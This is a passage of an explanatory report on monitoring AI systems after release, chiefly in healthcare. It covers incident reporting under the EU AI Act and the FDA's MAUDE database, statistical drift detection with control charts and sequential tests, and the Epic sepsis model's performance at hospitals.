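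Deployers' reports could be the best evidence, because a deployer such as a hospital has records of both the software's output and what happened to the patient. But the duty to report begins only once the deployer has identified a serious incident, and these are hard to identify. A doctor treating advanced sepsis on a ward has little reason to look up the label that triage software gave the patient the night before. If she makes the connection, managers may still hesitate to report it, because the report could be used as evidence that their own staff relied on the software too readily.

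Staff also notice many problems that nobody considers reportable. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, imagine triage software that doctors ignore because they find it useless. The software has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, so the doctors do not tell the manufacturer, and the manufacturer has nothing to report to the regulator.

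When staff do complain, they often use support tickets, which the provider or the hospital's IT department controls. Tickets arrive early and in large numbers, but they are short, and the people who sort them are looking for software faults. A nurse who writes "list order odd again" may have seen a very sick patient near the bottom of the list. A help desk whose managers count closed tickets will probably treat the ticket as a training problem. A provider could have a clinician read a sample of closed tickets every month, which would cost little. Staff who get no answer may also report outside the company, under separate legal protection.

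### What affected people can find out

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority takes complaints into account in its work, but the article does not require it to forward them to the provider. A complaint to the employer or bank may also stay in that organisation's files. But complaints are the only channel the affected person controls, and they can reveal harms that no log or medical record contains, such as a humiliating interview or a month without benefits.

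Article 86 gives some people affected by a decision the right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a system that serves one of the Act's listed uses, other than critical infrastructure. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose recruitment software rejects a woman because of a gap in her CV. If she asks for an explanation, she may learn that the gap counted against her, but not whether men with similar gaps were shortlisted. To find that out, she would need other applicants' results, which the employer and the provider hold.

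People can't use either right if they don't know that an AI system was involved. Article 26(11) therefore requires deployers of systems for listed uses to tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them, with separate rules for law enforcement. The duty covers emergency triage, which is a listed use, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. If such a device misreads a patient's scan, she may learn that AI was involved only if her doctor tells her. Even a proper notice may do little for someone who is unconscious when it is given, or who misses it in a long job application.

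### Incident databases and outside investigators

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect cases from many sectors. A provider can check them for failures in competitors' systems that its own might share. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that which incidents are tracked depends heavily on news coverage, and each database also applies its own criteria. The number of entries therefore reflects what journalists find interesting as well as how much harm occurs. A fatal crash will probably appear, while a benefits system that underpays 300 people in a small town may not.

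This also limits what researchers can conclude from such records. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Perez retained 1,213 of these, and the analysis found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. That may well reflect how rarely anyone intervenes. But a news story written on the day of the harm cannot mention a shutdown a month later, so some of those systems may have been stopped without the records showing it.

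Outsiders have trouble using official databases of medical devices. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 of them as they stood in May 2025. Most did not mark which devices use AI, and some regulators keep their databases closed to the public or open only part of them. Regulators typically keep approvals, adverse events and recalls in separate databases, and the same product may have different names in different countries. When Ong and colleagues searched for adverse events, automated text analysis was not accurate enough, so they had to screen reports by hand. In their view, people relying on these databases can avoid large hazards but not smaller ones.

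### Reports on AI medical devices

The United States offers a rare chance to study official reports on AI products in bulk. Its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs MAUDE, a database of reports on medical devices of all kinds. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Article 73 of the AI Act does not cover this kind of near miss.

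Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, of which 91 per cent described malfunctions. A laboratory system that identifies microbes had 319 reports and a blood-glucose monitor had 275, together 63 per cent of the total. They write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 per cent of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four largest product categories account for only 776, or 82 per cent. On either figure, most of the AI devices had few or no reports in the database.

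The concentration does not show that these two products are dangerous, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting and nobody knows how often people used each device. One user of the glucose monitor had inserted an expired cartridge. The only two reports of deaths in the data also concerned this monitor, but nothing indicated that it was to blame for either. A platform for remote heart monitoring had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the intended recipients.

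Many reports also lack basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Babic and colleagues give the figure as 73 per cent, although their counts, 610 of 943, come to 65 per cent. Most reports on devices of any kind omit the location, so the gap is not unique to AI. But it matters more for AI, because investigators can't tell that a model fails on one hospital's patients unless they know where the failures happened.

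Some failures would not appear even in perfect reports of individual cases. If a model gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease and she turns out to be healthy, that alone does not show a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the model gives the same 80 per cent to a hundred patients and only thirty have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated. Babic and colleagues point out that a system that collects reports case by case cannot reveal this.

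Most AI medical devices have no reported adverse events. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered devices cleared up to July 2023 and found reported adverse events for 5.2 per cent, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched both MAUDE and safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. They found no reports or notices for 826 of 903 AI devices, but those 826 included 22 of the 43 devices that were already under recall or were recalled later.

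In that study, devices with no reports or notices were recalled less often, at about 3 per cent against 27 per cent of the others. But anyone who relied on the reports and notices would have missed half of the recalled devices. The comparison is rough, since some recalls concern minor faults that never harmed anyone, and a search by product name can miss reports filed under another name.

Low numbers of reports could also mean that AI devices are safe, since many of them analyse images and never touch a patient. No study here measures what share of harms people report, and reports alone cannot show it. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16 per cent described actual harm and only 4 per cent near misses. Near misses far outnumber injuries in most workplaces, so people probably report few of them, though the way the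 analysts classified the reports may partly explain the low share.

### What a rise in reports can prove

An increase in reports can be almost as hard to interpret as a lack of reports, though it is easier to notice. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the system's first three years or so, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the manufacturer added AI in 2021, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured by November 2025. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

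The device's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that it sees no credible evidence of a causal connection. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, cannot establish fault on their own and sometimes describe the same incident twice. On the figures above, reports per year rose about ninefold, but the rate per operation did not change if surgeons also used the device nine times as often. Publicity about the lawsuits may also have prompted more reports. The surgeon's records might help show what happened in the two stroke cases, but a court order kept reporters from seeing them.

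Integra is right that the reports do not prove causation. But an unexplained ninefold rise is a strong signal, and the company can find out more easily than any outsider how many operations the reports are drawn from.

Other manufacturers gave similar replies. Samsung Medison said that a report that its ultrasound software had mislabeled fetal body parts did not indicate a safety issue. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems with data display and declined to explain every case fully. Medtronic may be correct, but outsiders cannot verify its conclusion.

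Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices that the FDA lists as using AI. About 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. A doctor who sees a wrong reading often can't tell whether a sensor, the model or a colleague caused it, so a search for "algorithm" will miss many relevant reports. The FDA also has fewer people to read the reports, after about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a key unit left during the staff cuts of early 2025.

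### Why silence is weak evidence of safety

Suppose twelve hospitals together use triage software 50,000 times a month, and it seriously harms one patient in every 10,000 uses. Over six months, it will harm about thirty patients. If people report 5 per cent of such harms (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), the provider can expect 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 reports in that time. If reports arrive independently, the probability that the provider receives none in those six months is *e*^−1.5, or about 22 per cent.

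It takes a year for the provider to have a 95 per cent chance of receiving at least one report, and by then about sixty people will have been harmed. A single report is also easy to dismiss, and after six months there is a 56 per cent chance that the provider has received at most one. In those six months, a single hospital can expect only two or three of its patients to be harmed, and there is an 88 per cent chance that it files no report.

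Six months without a report should still make the provider slightly more confident that the software is harmless. Suppose the provider initially thinks the software is equally likely to be harmless or to harm one patient in 10,000. The probability of receiving no reports is 1 if the software is harmless and 0.22 if it is harmful, so the probability that it is harmful falls from 50 per cent to 0.22/1.22, or about 18 per cent. But if people report just 1 per cent of harms, it falls only to 43 per cent. A provider that doesn't know its reporting rate cannot tell how much the lack of reports should reassure it.

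### Looking for harm instead of waiting for reports

A provider can follow up a random sample of cases, and clinicians should then check whether each label was right, even when the patient recovered. Suppose one label in 500 is dangerously wrong and one in twenty of these errors leads to harm, which again makes one harm per 10,000 uses. A sample of 1,500 patients, only 3 per cent of one month's total, will contain 0.15 harmed patients on average, so a reviewer who looks only for injuries will probably find nothing. The same sample has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one dangerous error.

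Under Section 522 of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can also order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already on the market. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), a paper for the think tank Paragon Institute, proposes inspecting how AI devices perform in use if there are objective concerns about the consistency of their output. This would save effort, but because it depends on someone having raised a concern, it would do little about devices whose failures nobody has reported.

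**Linking logs to outcomes.** A hospital could match each triage label to later intensive care admissions and deaths. In the example above, this could reveal most of the thirty harms rather than the one or two that people report. Someone would still have to check whether the label contributed. The hospital would also need a lawful basis for combining the records, a way to identify the same patient in both, and logs kept until the outcome is known. In recruitment, linkage mostly fails because nobody records how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

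The American College of Radiology has launched the ASSESS-AI registry to collect data on how radiology systems perform in use. Ong and colleagues describe its aim but report no results, and they say a robust strategy for monitoring AI devices after release has yet to be determined. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report to the FDA every quarter if the training data or conditions of use have changed significantly. Manufacturers would also check whether the device treats similar patients alike. These quarterly reports could reveal a miscalibrated model that individual reports miss, if the manufacturer has outcomes to compare with the model's outputs.

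The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft template, has fields for the software version, the dates the incident happened and was detected, the initial reporter and the likely causality. With the version and dates, an authority could see whether reports began after an update. But the template counts harm by the "estimated number of users affected", and the people harmed are often not users. For triage software, a provider could truthfully report one affected user, a nurse, and leave out forty harmed patients. The template also has no field for the age, sex or ethnicity of those harmed, which an authority would need to notice that the harm falls mainly on one group.

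The American experience suggests that a form alone is not enough to obtain the information. The glucose monitor's manufacturer noted in one report that the user had refused to help with troubleshooting, and in another that repeated enquiries had gone unanswered. A provider can avoid some of these gaps by having the software copy its version, the time and the site from the log into the form. The Commission should also add a field for the number of times deployers used the system in the same period. Many providers could supply that figure easily, and without it an authority cannot tell whether a system has many reports because it is dangerous or because it is widely used.

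## Detecting a fall in performance that endangers people

A hospital that links its sepsis software to patients' outcomes can keep track of which confirmed cases the software caught and which it missed. A few misses in a row may be due to chance. Statistical monitoring helps staff decide when misses reflect a real fall in performance, early enough to protect the next patients and without a false alarm every month. An alarm alone does not prove that performance has fallen.

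### Two kinds of drift

Software that predicts sepsis estimates a patient's risk from inputs such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Statisticians call drift covariate shift when it changes the mix of patients, and concept shift when it changes how often patients with the same inputs turn out to be ill. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with an imaginary sepsis model that uses only age. If more young adults arrive, nobody is in greater danger, because the training data contained many young adults and their risk is low and easy to predict. If the new patients are much older than those in the training data, the predictions may be badly wrong. If a new microbe makes children severely ill, the ages of the patients may stay the same while the model underestimates the risk to every infected child.

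Staff who compare only the inputs would therefore get an alarm about the young adults but not about the children. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. A hospital can test the inputs immediately because it doesn't need outcomes, but only the performance test gives direct evidence of whether patients are in danger.

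Many causes of drift are routine. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, lists changes to imaging equipment and protocols, software updates that alter the noise in an image, and changes in the local population. It advises users to expect a model's performance to decline even if the model itself doesn't change. The pandemic was a more unusual cause. Scientific American reported that an algorithm at Penn Medicine performed worse during the pandemic, and quoted an expert who believes that several others did too.

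The supplier of a large language model can also update or retire it while a hospital is using it. Keyes (2025), a data scientist at Stanford Health Care, described in a talk how his team prepares for this. For important tasks, clinicians record the right answer for a set of patients, for example whether each of a hundred patients should see a specialist. The team then runs every new model on the same set before deciding whether to switch.

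### Choosing a measure that follows the harm

Overall accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. In this invented example, it stays the same while the number of missed patients doubles:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis whom the software missed | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Patients without sepsis whom it wrongly flagged | 500 of 9,900 | 490 of 9,900 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.9% | 94.9% |

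Accuracy gives missed patients and false alerts the same weight, so it stays the same if a system misses ten more patients but raises ten fewer false alerts. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss an app advertised as detecting melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that never detected it could be about as accurate.

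Medical studies often report the AUC (or AUROC) instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can also fail to show a dangerous change. If a faulty update halved every score, the AUC would stay the same while many sick patients fell below the threshold for an alert.

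For sepsis, the miss rate is the measure most closely tied to harm. A provider should track it together with the number of false alerts, because software that flagged every patient would miss no cases, but nurses would soon learn to ignore it. An average over all patients can also hide a fall in performance that affects only one group. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a system's lifetime. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that "accuracy" here means how well a system does its job, not the statistic of that name. The provider must justify its choice of measures in the technical documentation, and overall accuracy alone would be hard to justify for a disease that few patients have.

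### Weekly checks and control charts

Suppose a hospital checks the miss rate every week and raises an alarm whenever a result that bad would occur by chance only 5 per cent of the time. If nothing has changed and the weeks are independent, the hospital can expect two or three false alarms a year, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93 per cent. If it instead tests all the cases to date each week, the probability rises more slowly, but a false alarm is still certain if the checks continue for long enough. A stricter threshold for each check solves the problem only if the hospital decides in advance how many checks it will make.

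Factories have long used control charts for this kind of problem. The simplest chart plots each week's miss rate against a limit, usually three standard deviations above the accepted rate. With 50 confirmed cases a week and an accepted miss rate of 10 per cent, the limit is about 22.7 per cent, so 12 or more misses in a week raise an alarm. False alarms then occur about once every six years. But if the true miss rate doubles to 20 per cent, each week has only about a 29 per cent chance of raising an alarm, so detection takes three or four weeks on average. A system that missed nine cases every week would never raise an alarm, although the expected number at the accepted rate is five.

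This chart treats each week separately, so it can miss a small but lasting rise. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from one case to the next, so such a rise eventually crosses the limit. Sequential tests also accumulate evidence, and some limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

### One test from start to finish

In this example, clinicians accept that the software misses 10 per cent of patients with sepsis and fear a rise to 20 per cent. They start a running total at 1 and update it after every confirmed case. A missed case multiplies the total by 2, because misses are twice as likely at the feared rate as at the accepted one (0.20/0.10). A caught case multiplies it by 8/9 (0.80/0.90), so about six caught cases cancel out one miss. They raise an alarm when the total reaches 20. Five misses in a row at the start would be enough, since 2^5 is 32.

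If the true miss rate is 10 per cent, the expected multiplier is 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 8/9 = 1. The total then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and plays a fair game. Her chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 5 per cent, because if it were higher, she could stop at €20 and make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often staff check the total, so they can do so after every patient or once a quarter. Rao and colleagues list the best frequency of monitoring among the field's open questions, but with this kind of test, frequent checks do not add false alarms.

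At the feared rate, the logarithm of the total grows by an average of 0.20 × ln 2 + 0.80 × ln(8/9), or about 0.0444, per case. The test ends when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or about 3.00, which takes about 68 confirmed cases on average. The exact average is a few cases higher because the last miss usually carries the total past 20. The number of cases needed also varies widely by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly 60. After 68 cases, the software will have missed about fourteen patients, seven more than the clinicians had accepted.

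How long it takes to collect 68 cases depends on the hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,345 hospital visits with sepsis in four months at the University of Michigan and 1,850 in about a year at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The table also includes a hypothetical small hospital with five cases a month. The last column applies the same test to software that misses far more patients, with an accepted miss rate of 40 per cent and a feared rate of 50 per cent.

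| Hospital | Confirmed cases a month | Average time to alarm, 10% against 20% | Average time to alarm, 40% against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 336 | 6 days | 13 days |
| MetroHealth | 146 | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| Small hospital | 5 | 14 months | 29 months |
| Twelve such hospitals together | 60 | 5 weeks | 11 weeks |

The last column is closer to what sepsis models achieve. Wong and colleagues chose thresholds at which the software caught 60 per cent of cases, so it missed 40 per cent. If the miss rate again rises by ten percentage points, to 50 per cent, the multipliers are 1.25 for a missed case and 5/6 for a caught one. Each case provides less evidence than before, so the test needs about 147 cases.

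This test alone gives the small hospital's patients little protection. The provider can combine cases from all twelve hospitals, which is a strong reason for deployers to share their cases. But if something has gone wrong at only one hospital, such as a faulty connection to the laboratory, the cases from the other eleven will make the problem harder to detect.

The test also becomes slower after the software has worked well for a long time. After 200 cases at the accepted rate, the total will typically have fallen to about 0.0007. If the miss rate then doubles, the alarm will take about 230 further cases instead of 68. The usual remedy is to reset the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which turns the test into a CUSUM. A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, however, and staff can control only the average time until it does. With an alarm threshold of 1,000, that average is at least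 1,000 confirmed cases, or about three months at Michigan and almost 17 years at the small hospital. If the miss rate rises to the feared level, the alarm takes about 156 cases on average, even if the rise begins just after a reset.

### Ignoring harmless drift

Conformal test martingales are a related group of methods that do not need an accepted rate and a feared rate. For each new patient, they measure how far the prediction was from the outcome and rank that error among the errors for earlier patients. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so nobody can expect to make money by betting on the ranks. If an imaginary bettor's money grows twentyfold, that is therefore evidence of change. If the alarm is raised at that point, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is again at most one in twenty.

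These methods also raise alarms about harmless changes, such as the arrival of more young adults. Prinster and colleagues address this by giving more weight to earlier patients who resemble the current ones. A second test, which looks only at the inputs, helps to find the cause of an alarm. If both tests raise an alarm, the new patients probably differ too much from the old ones for the weighting to correct for the difference. If only the main test raises one, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

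An experiment on US medical spending data first introduced a population shift that did not make the prediction intervals less reliable. Only the standard unweighted method raised needless alarms. When the shift was harmful, the weighted method took about 116 observations to detect it, compared with 115 for the unweighted method and 537 for an older sequential test that tracks errors directly. Weighting therefore reduced needless alarms but did not speed up detection.

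In early versions of the paper, a theorem left out a necessary condition. The corrected version gives a counterexample with three observations and explains why the experiments are unaffected. The experiments used existing datasets, including bicycle rentals and images, so they do not show how the method would perform in a working hospital. The method also needs data on outcomes. A common error measure treats an overestimate of risk the same as an equally large underestimate, so a hospital worried about missed cases would have to choose a measure that treats the two differently.

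### When the truth comes late or never

All these tests depend on ground truth, which can take a long time to obtain. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months. Outcomes in acute care were usually available within hours or days, but those for diagnosis and imaging took weeks. An overlooked tumour may not be discovered for years.

Delays in diagnosis can also bias the results. When sepsis software flags a patient, doctors order tests and may confirm the disease the same evening, but a patient it misses may not be diagnosed until days later. Early counts will therefore include too many of the cases the software caught and make it look more accurate than it is. Staff can avoid this by waiting the same length of time, perhaps 30 days, before counting each patient, but any warning of a fall in performance then comes a month later.

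Waiting does not help with missed patients who never get a diagnosis. Suppose the true miss rate has risen to 20 per cent, but a quarter of the missed patients are never diagnosed. The observed rate is then 0.15/0.95, or about 16 per cent, and the alarm takes about 290 confirmed cases instead of 68. If half are never diagnosed, the observed rate is 11 per cent, the total tends to fall, and the test will probably never raise an alarm. This can happen in practice, because the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used counts only patients for whom doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so their figures leave out anyone whom both the software and the doctors overlooked.

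Several methods are designed to estimate harm before outcomes are known. One uses the software's own risk estimates. If the software labels 1,000 patients as low risk and their average estimated risk is 0.5 per cent, about five of them should have sepsis. This works only if the estimates are well calibrated. If a new microbe doubles the true risk, about ten patients will have sepsis, but the estimate will still be five.

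Another method recalculates the miss rate using earlier patients whose outcomes are known, giving more weight to those who resemble current patients. It assumes that patients with the same inputs still have the same risk. It also needs enough similar patients in the earlier data. If almost none were over ninety, weighting cannot show how the software performs on a ward where most patients are.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* surveys methods for medical images that compare image features, scanner information or the model's outputs with reference data. These methods can detect a new scanner quickly, but they estimate how much the data have changed, not how many patients the software has missed. A policy brief by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) presents a method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction by a brain-bleed detector and warns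 the clinician when confidence is low. Such a warning can protect a patient before anyone knows the outcome. But it will fail when the confidence estimate is wrong, and drift can also cause that error.

When a language model works from a patient's chart, the chart can partly replace ground truth. Keyes describes how Stanford breaks a model's answer into separate claims and has another model check each one against the patient's notes. The share of unsupported claims is an estimate of how often the first model makes things up. In one monthly report, GPT-4o mini, an ageing model, had a much higher rate than the other two models, and the team recommended replacing it. The method assumes that the checking model is reliable and the chart is correct. It also does not detect omissions, so a summary that leaves out a dangerous allergy could get a perfect score.

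None of these methods can detect a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs if the inputs and the software's outputs look the same as before. To detect such a change, clinicians still have to check a random sample of patients, including some whom the software classified as healthy.

### When treatment hides the outcome

Sometimes the software's warning changes the outcome. If it warns that a patient is likely to develop septic shock, a doctor may give antibiotics that prevent it. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with high scores would have gone into shock, and treatment prevents it in 30 of them. The records then show only ten cases, and the software seems to have overestimated the risk fourfold. If the provider retrained the model on these records, it would learn to rate such patients as fairly safe.

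*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a hospital can avoid the problem by monitoring the model only on patients who received standard care without the extra treatment. The extra treatment hasn't altered these patients' outcomes, but most of them had low risk scores. As doctors come to trust the model and treat more of the high-risk patients, the overall error rate and the AUC among the remaining patients will change even if the model is as good as before.

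They therefore monitor calibration at each level of predicted risk. For example, they check whether about 30 per cent of the untreated patients given a 30 per cent risk by the software had the event. With this comparison, it no longer matters that few high-risk patients remain untreated, provided that one of two assumptions holds.

The simpler assumption is that, among patients with the same score and the same values of any other recorded factors the monitoring accounts for, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This assumption fails if doctors use signs that nobody records, such as grey skin, to decide which patients are sicker and treat them.

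The other assumption allows for such hidden knowledge but requires its effect to stay constant over time. If doctors pick out the sicker patients, the untreated patients with a score of 30 per cent may have a true risk of only 20 per cent. If this ten-point gap stays the same, a rise from 20 to 35 per cent among untreated patients still means a rise of 15 points for everyone with that score. In symbols, the difference between E[*Y*(0) | score = *q*] and E[*Y*(0) | score = *q*, untreated] may depend on *q* but not on time, where *Y*(0) is the outcome without the extra treatment.

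Feng and colleagues use a CUSUM chart with a moving limit to detect a change. At each step, they simulate many sequences of outcomes in which calibration has not changed, and set the limit so that only a chosen share would have raised an alarm by then. In simulations with a target false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the actual rate was too high when there were few baseline data but approached the target as the baseline grew.

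Their simulations also show when doctors' trust in the model delays detection. In the most extreme case, doctors treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent and almost nobody below it. If the model had deteriorated mainly for the patients at highest risk, detection took much longer, because almost all of them were treated and few were left to monitor. If it had deteriorated equally at both ends of the scale, trust made little difference. When doctors' hidden selection changed at the same moment as the model's performance, so that the second assumption failed, the probability of detecting the change fell by 30 per cent. Feng and colleagues consider this worst case unlikely, but doctors who see a model getting worse may well start to rely more on their own judgement, which would change their hidden selection.

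Retraining the model can delay or prevent an alarm. In simulations, it delayed the median alarm by 80 observations after a large shift, because detecting such a shift takes only a few observations while repairing the model takes many more. After a small shift, retraining often repaired the model first, so fewer than half the runs raised an alarm. With real data on nausea after surgery, the chart raised an alarm about an unchanged risk calculator during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. Retraining can therefore protect patients, but the provider must keep retraining data separate from monitoring data.

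If doctors treat nearly all high-risk patients, a hospital can learn more by randomly withholding the software's advice for some patients. Feng and colleagues mention this as an option where it is ethical. It would be hard to defend for their main example, a sepsis system that reduced deaths in hospital. It is easier to justify for software with no proven benefit yet, which is also where a hospital most needs the information.

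### The Epic sepsis model

The American health-records company Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Three years later, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 per cent), although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

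Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Part of the dispute was over which patients counted as having sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's definition, based on billing codes alone, was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though its analysis was not wrong. Later evidence supports the researchers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a pooled AUC of 0.65 across more than 900,000 cases. However, results vary so much between hospitals that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

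None of this shows that the model got worse over time. It may have performed badly at Michigan from the first day, in which case a test that detects only change would have used the bad performance as its baseline. A test with a fixed accepted rate does not have this weakness. Even with an accepted miss rate of 40 per cent and a feared rate of 50 per cent, it would have raised an alarm after about 35 confirmed cases at a true rate of 67 per cent.

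The second version, from 2022, uses a different kind of model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version performed better than the original at every site. The threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases still ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's scale of 0 to 100, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be dangerous. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours.

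The 60 per cent figure leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. The study excluded them because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. At Michigan, they made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the software caught only about 42 per cent of all cases there (0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42). A hospital that monitors only patients with usable scores will overlook these people.

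The software's influence on doctors causes a different problem here than in septic shock. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alert can help create the case it seems to have predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. They found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, but all four sites had already used alerts from the old version, so the earlier rates may contain the same bias.

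By August 2025, the evidence against the original version had been public for four years. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used it that month, while 731 hospitals in 95 organisations used the new version.

### Hospital programmes and their cost

Many hospitals do not monitor their AI systems. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national survey in which 58.1 per cent of US hospitals did some monitoring after introducing AI in 2024, and most of the hospitals that did had no continuous detection of drift. Manufacturers rarely plan for monitoring either. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. In interviews for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, staff at most institutions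 described improvised methods. One medical informatics chief said his centre had monitored nothing five years earlier and had later decided to check its models "once a year at least".

An annual check is better than none, but it can leave a dangerous fault in place for a year. It can also give a misleading picture of performance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* mentions a COVID-19 model whose AUC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74, so the result of a single check would have depended on the week.

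Stanford Health Care has one of the more developed monitoring programmes. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes its three-part framework. Staff check that each system runs properly and that changes to other hospital software have not disrupted it. They also check that its outputs remain accurate as medical practice changes, and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians, because even an accurate system does not help if nobody acts on its outputs. A written plan for each system specifies what to measure, when to review it, who is responsible and what to do when a measure changes.

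Keyes gives an example from the hospital's chatbot for patient records, which more than 4,000 clinicians have used. Data scientists also use its underlying software to suggest which patients should see a specialist. A clinician reviews each suggestion and the evidence for it, and the records system stores the decision. If clinicians start to disagree with the suggestions more often, the data team looks for the cause, such as a change in how doctors write their notes. The decisions serve as labels, and collecting them takes little extra work because reviewing suggestions is already part of the clinicians' job. But clinicians can agree with a suggestion that is wrong. If they grow too trusting, they will disagree less often, and the measure will improve while patients become less safe. An occasional review by a clinician who has not seen the software's suggestion would help to reveal this.

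Labels from experts are otherwise expensive. Keyes said of the cost of hiring clinicians to label data that "whatever number you're thinking of, it's too low". *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) found that scoring guides written by clinicians cost about 1,000 times as much as those written by a language model. The cheaper guides make it possible to check far more outputs, but clinicians still need to check some outputs themselves, because a dangerous error that a guide doesn't cover will be missed every time it occurs.

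There are few published figures on how much staff time monitoring takes. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes monitoring as recurring work, such as the weekly reviews and dashboards at UW Health in Wisconsin. It warns that hospitals may treat this work as general IT overhead without asking whether existing staff have time for it. IHI, an American health care improvement organisation, reports that some hospitals make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model, but that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

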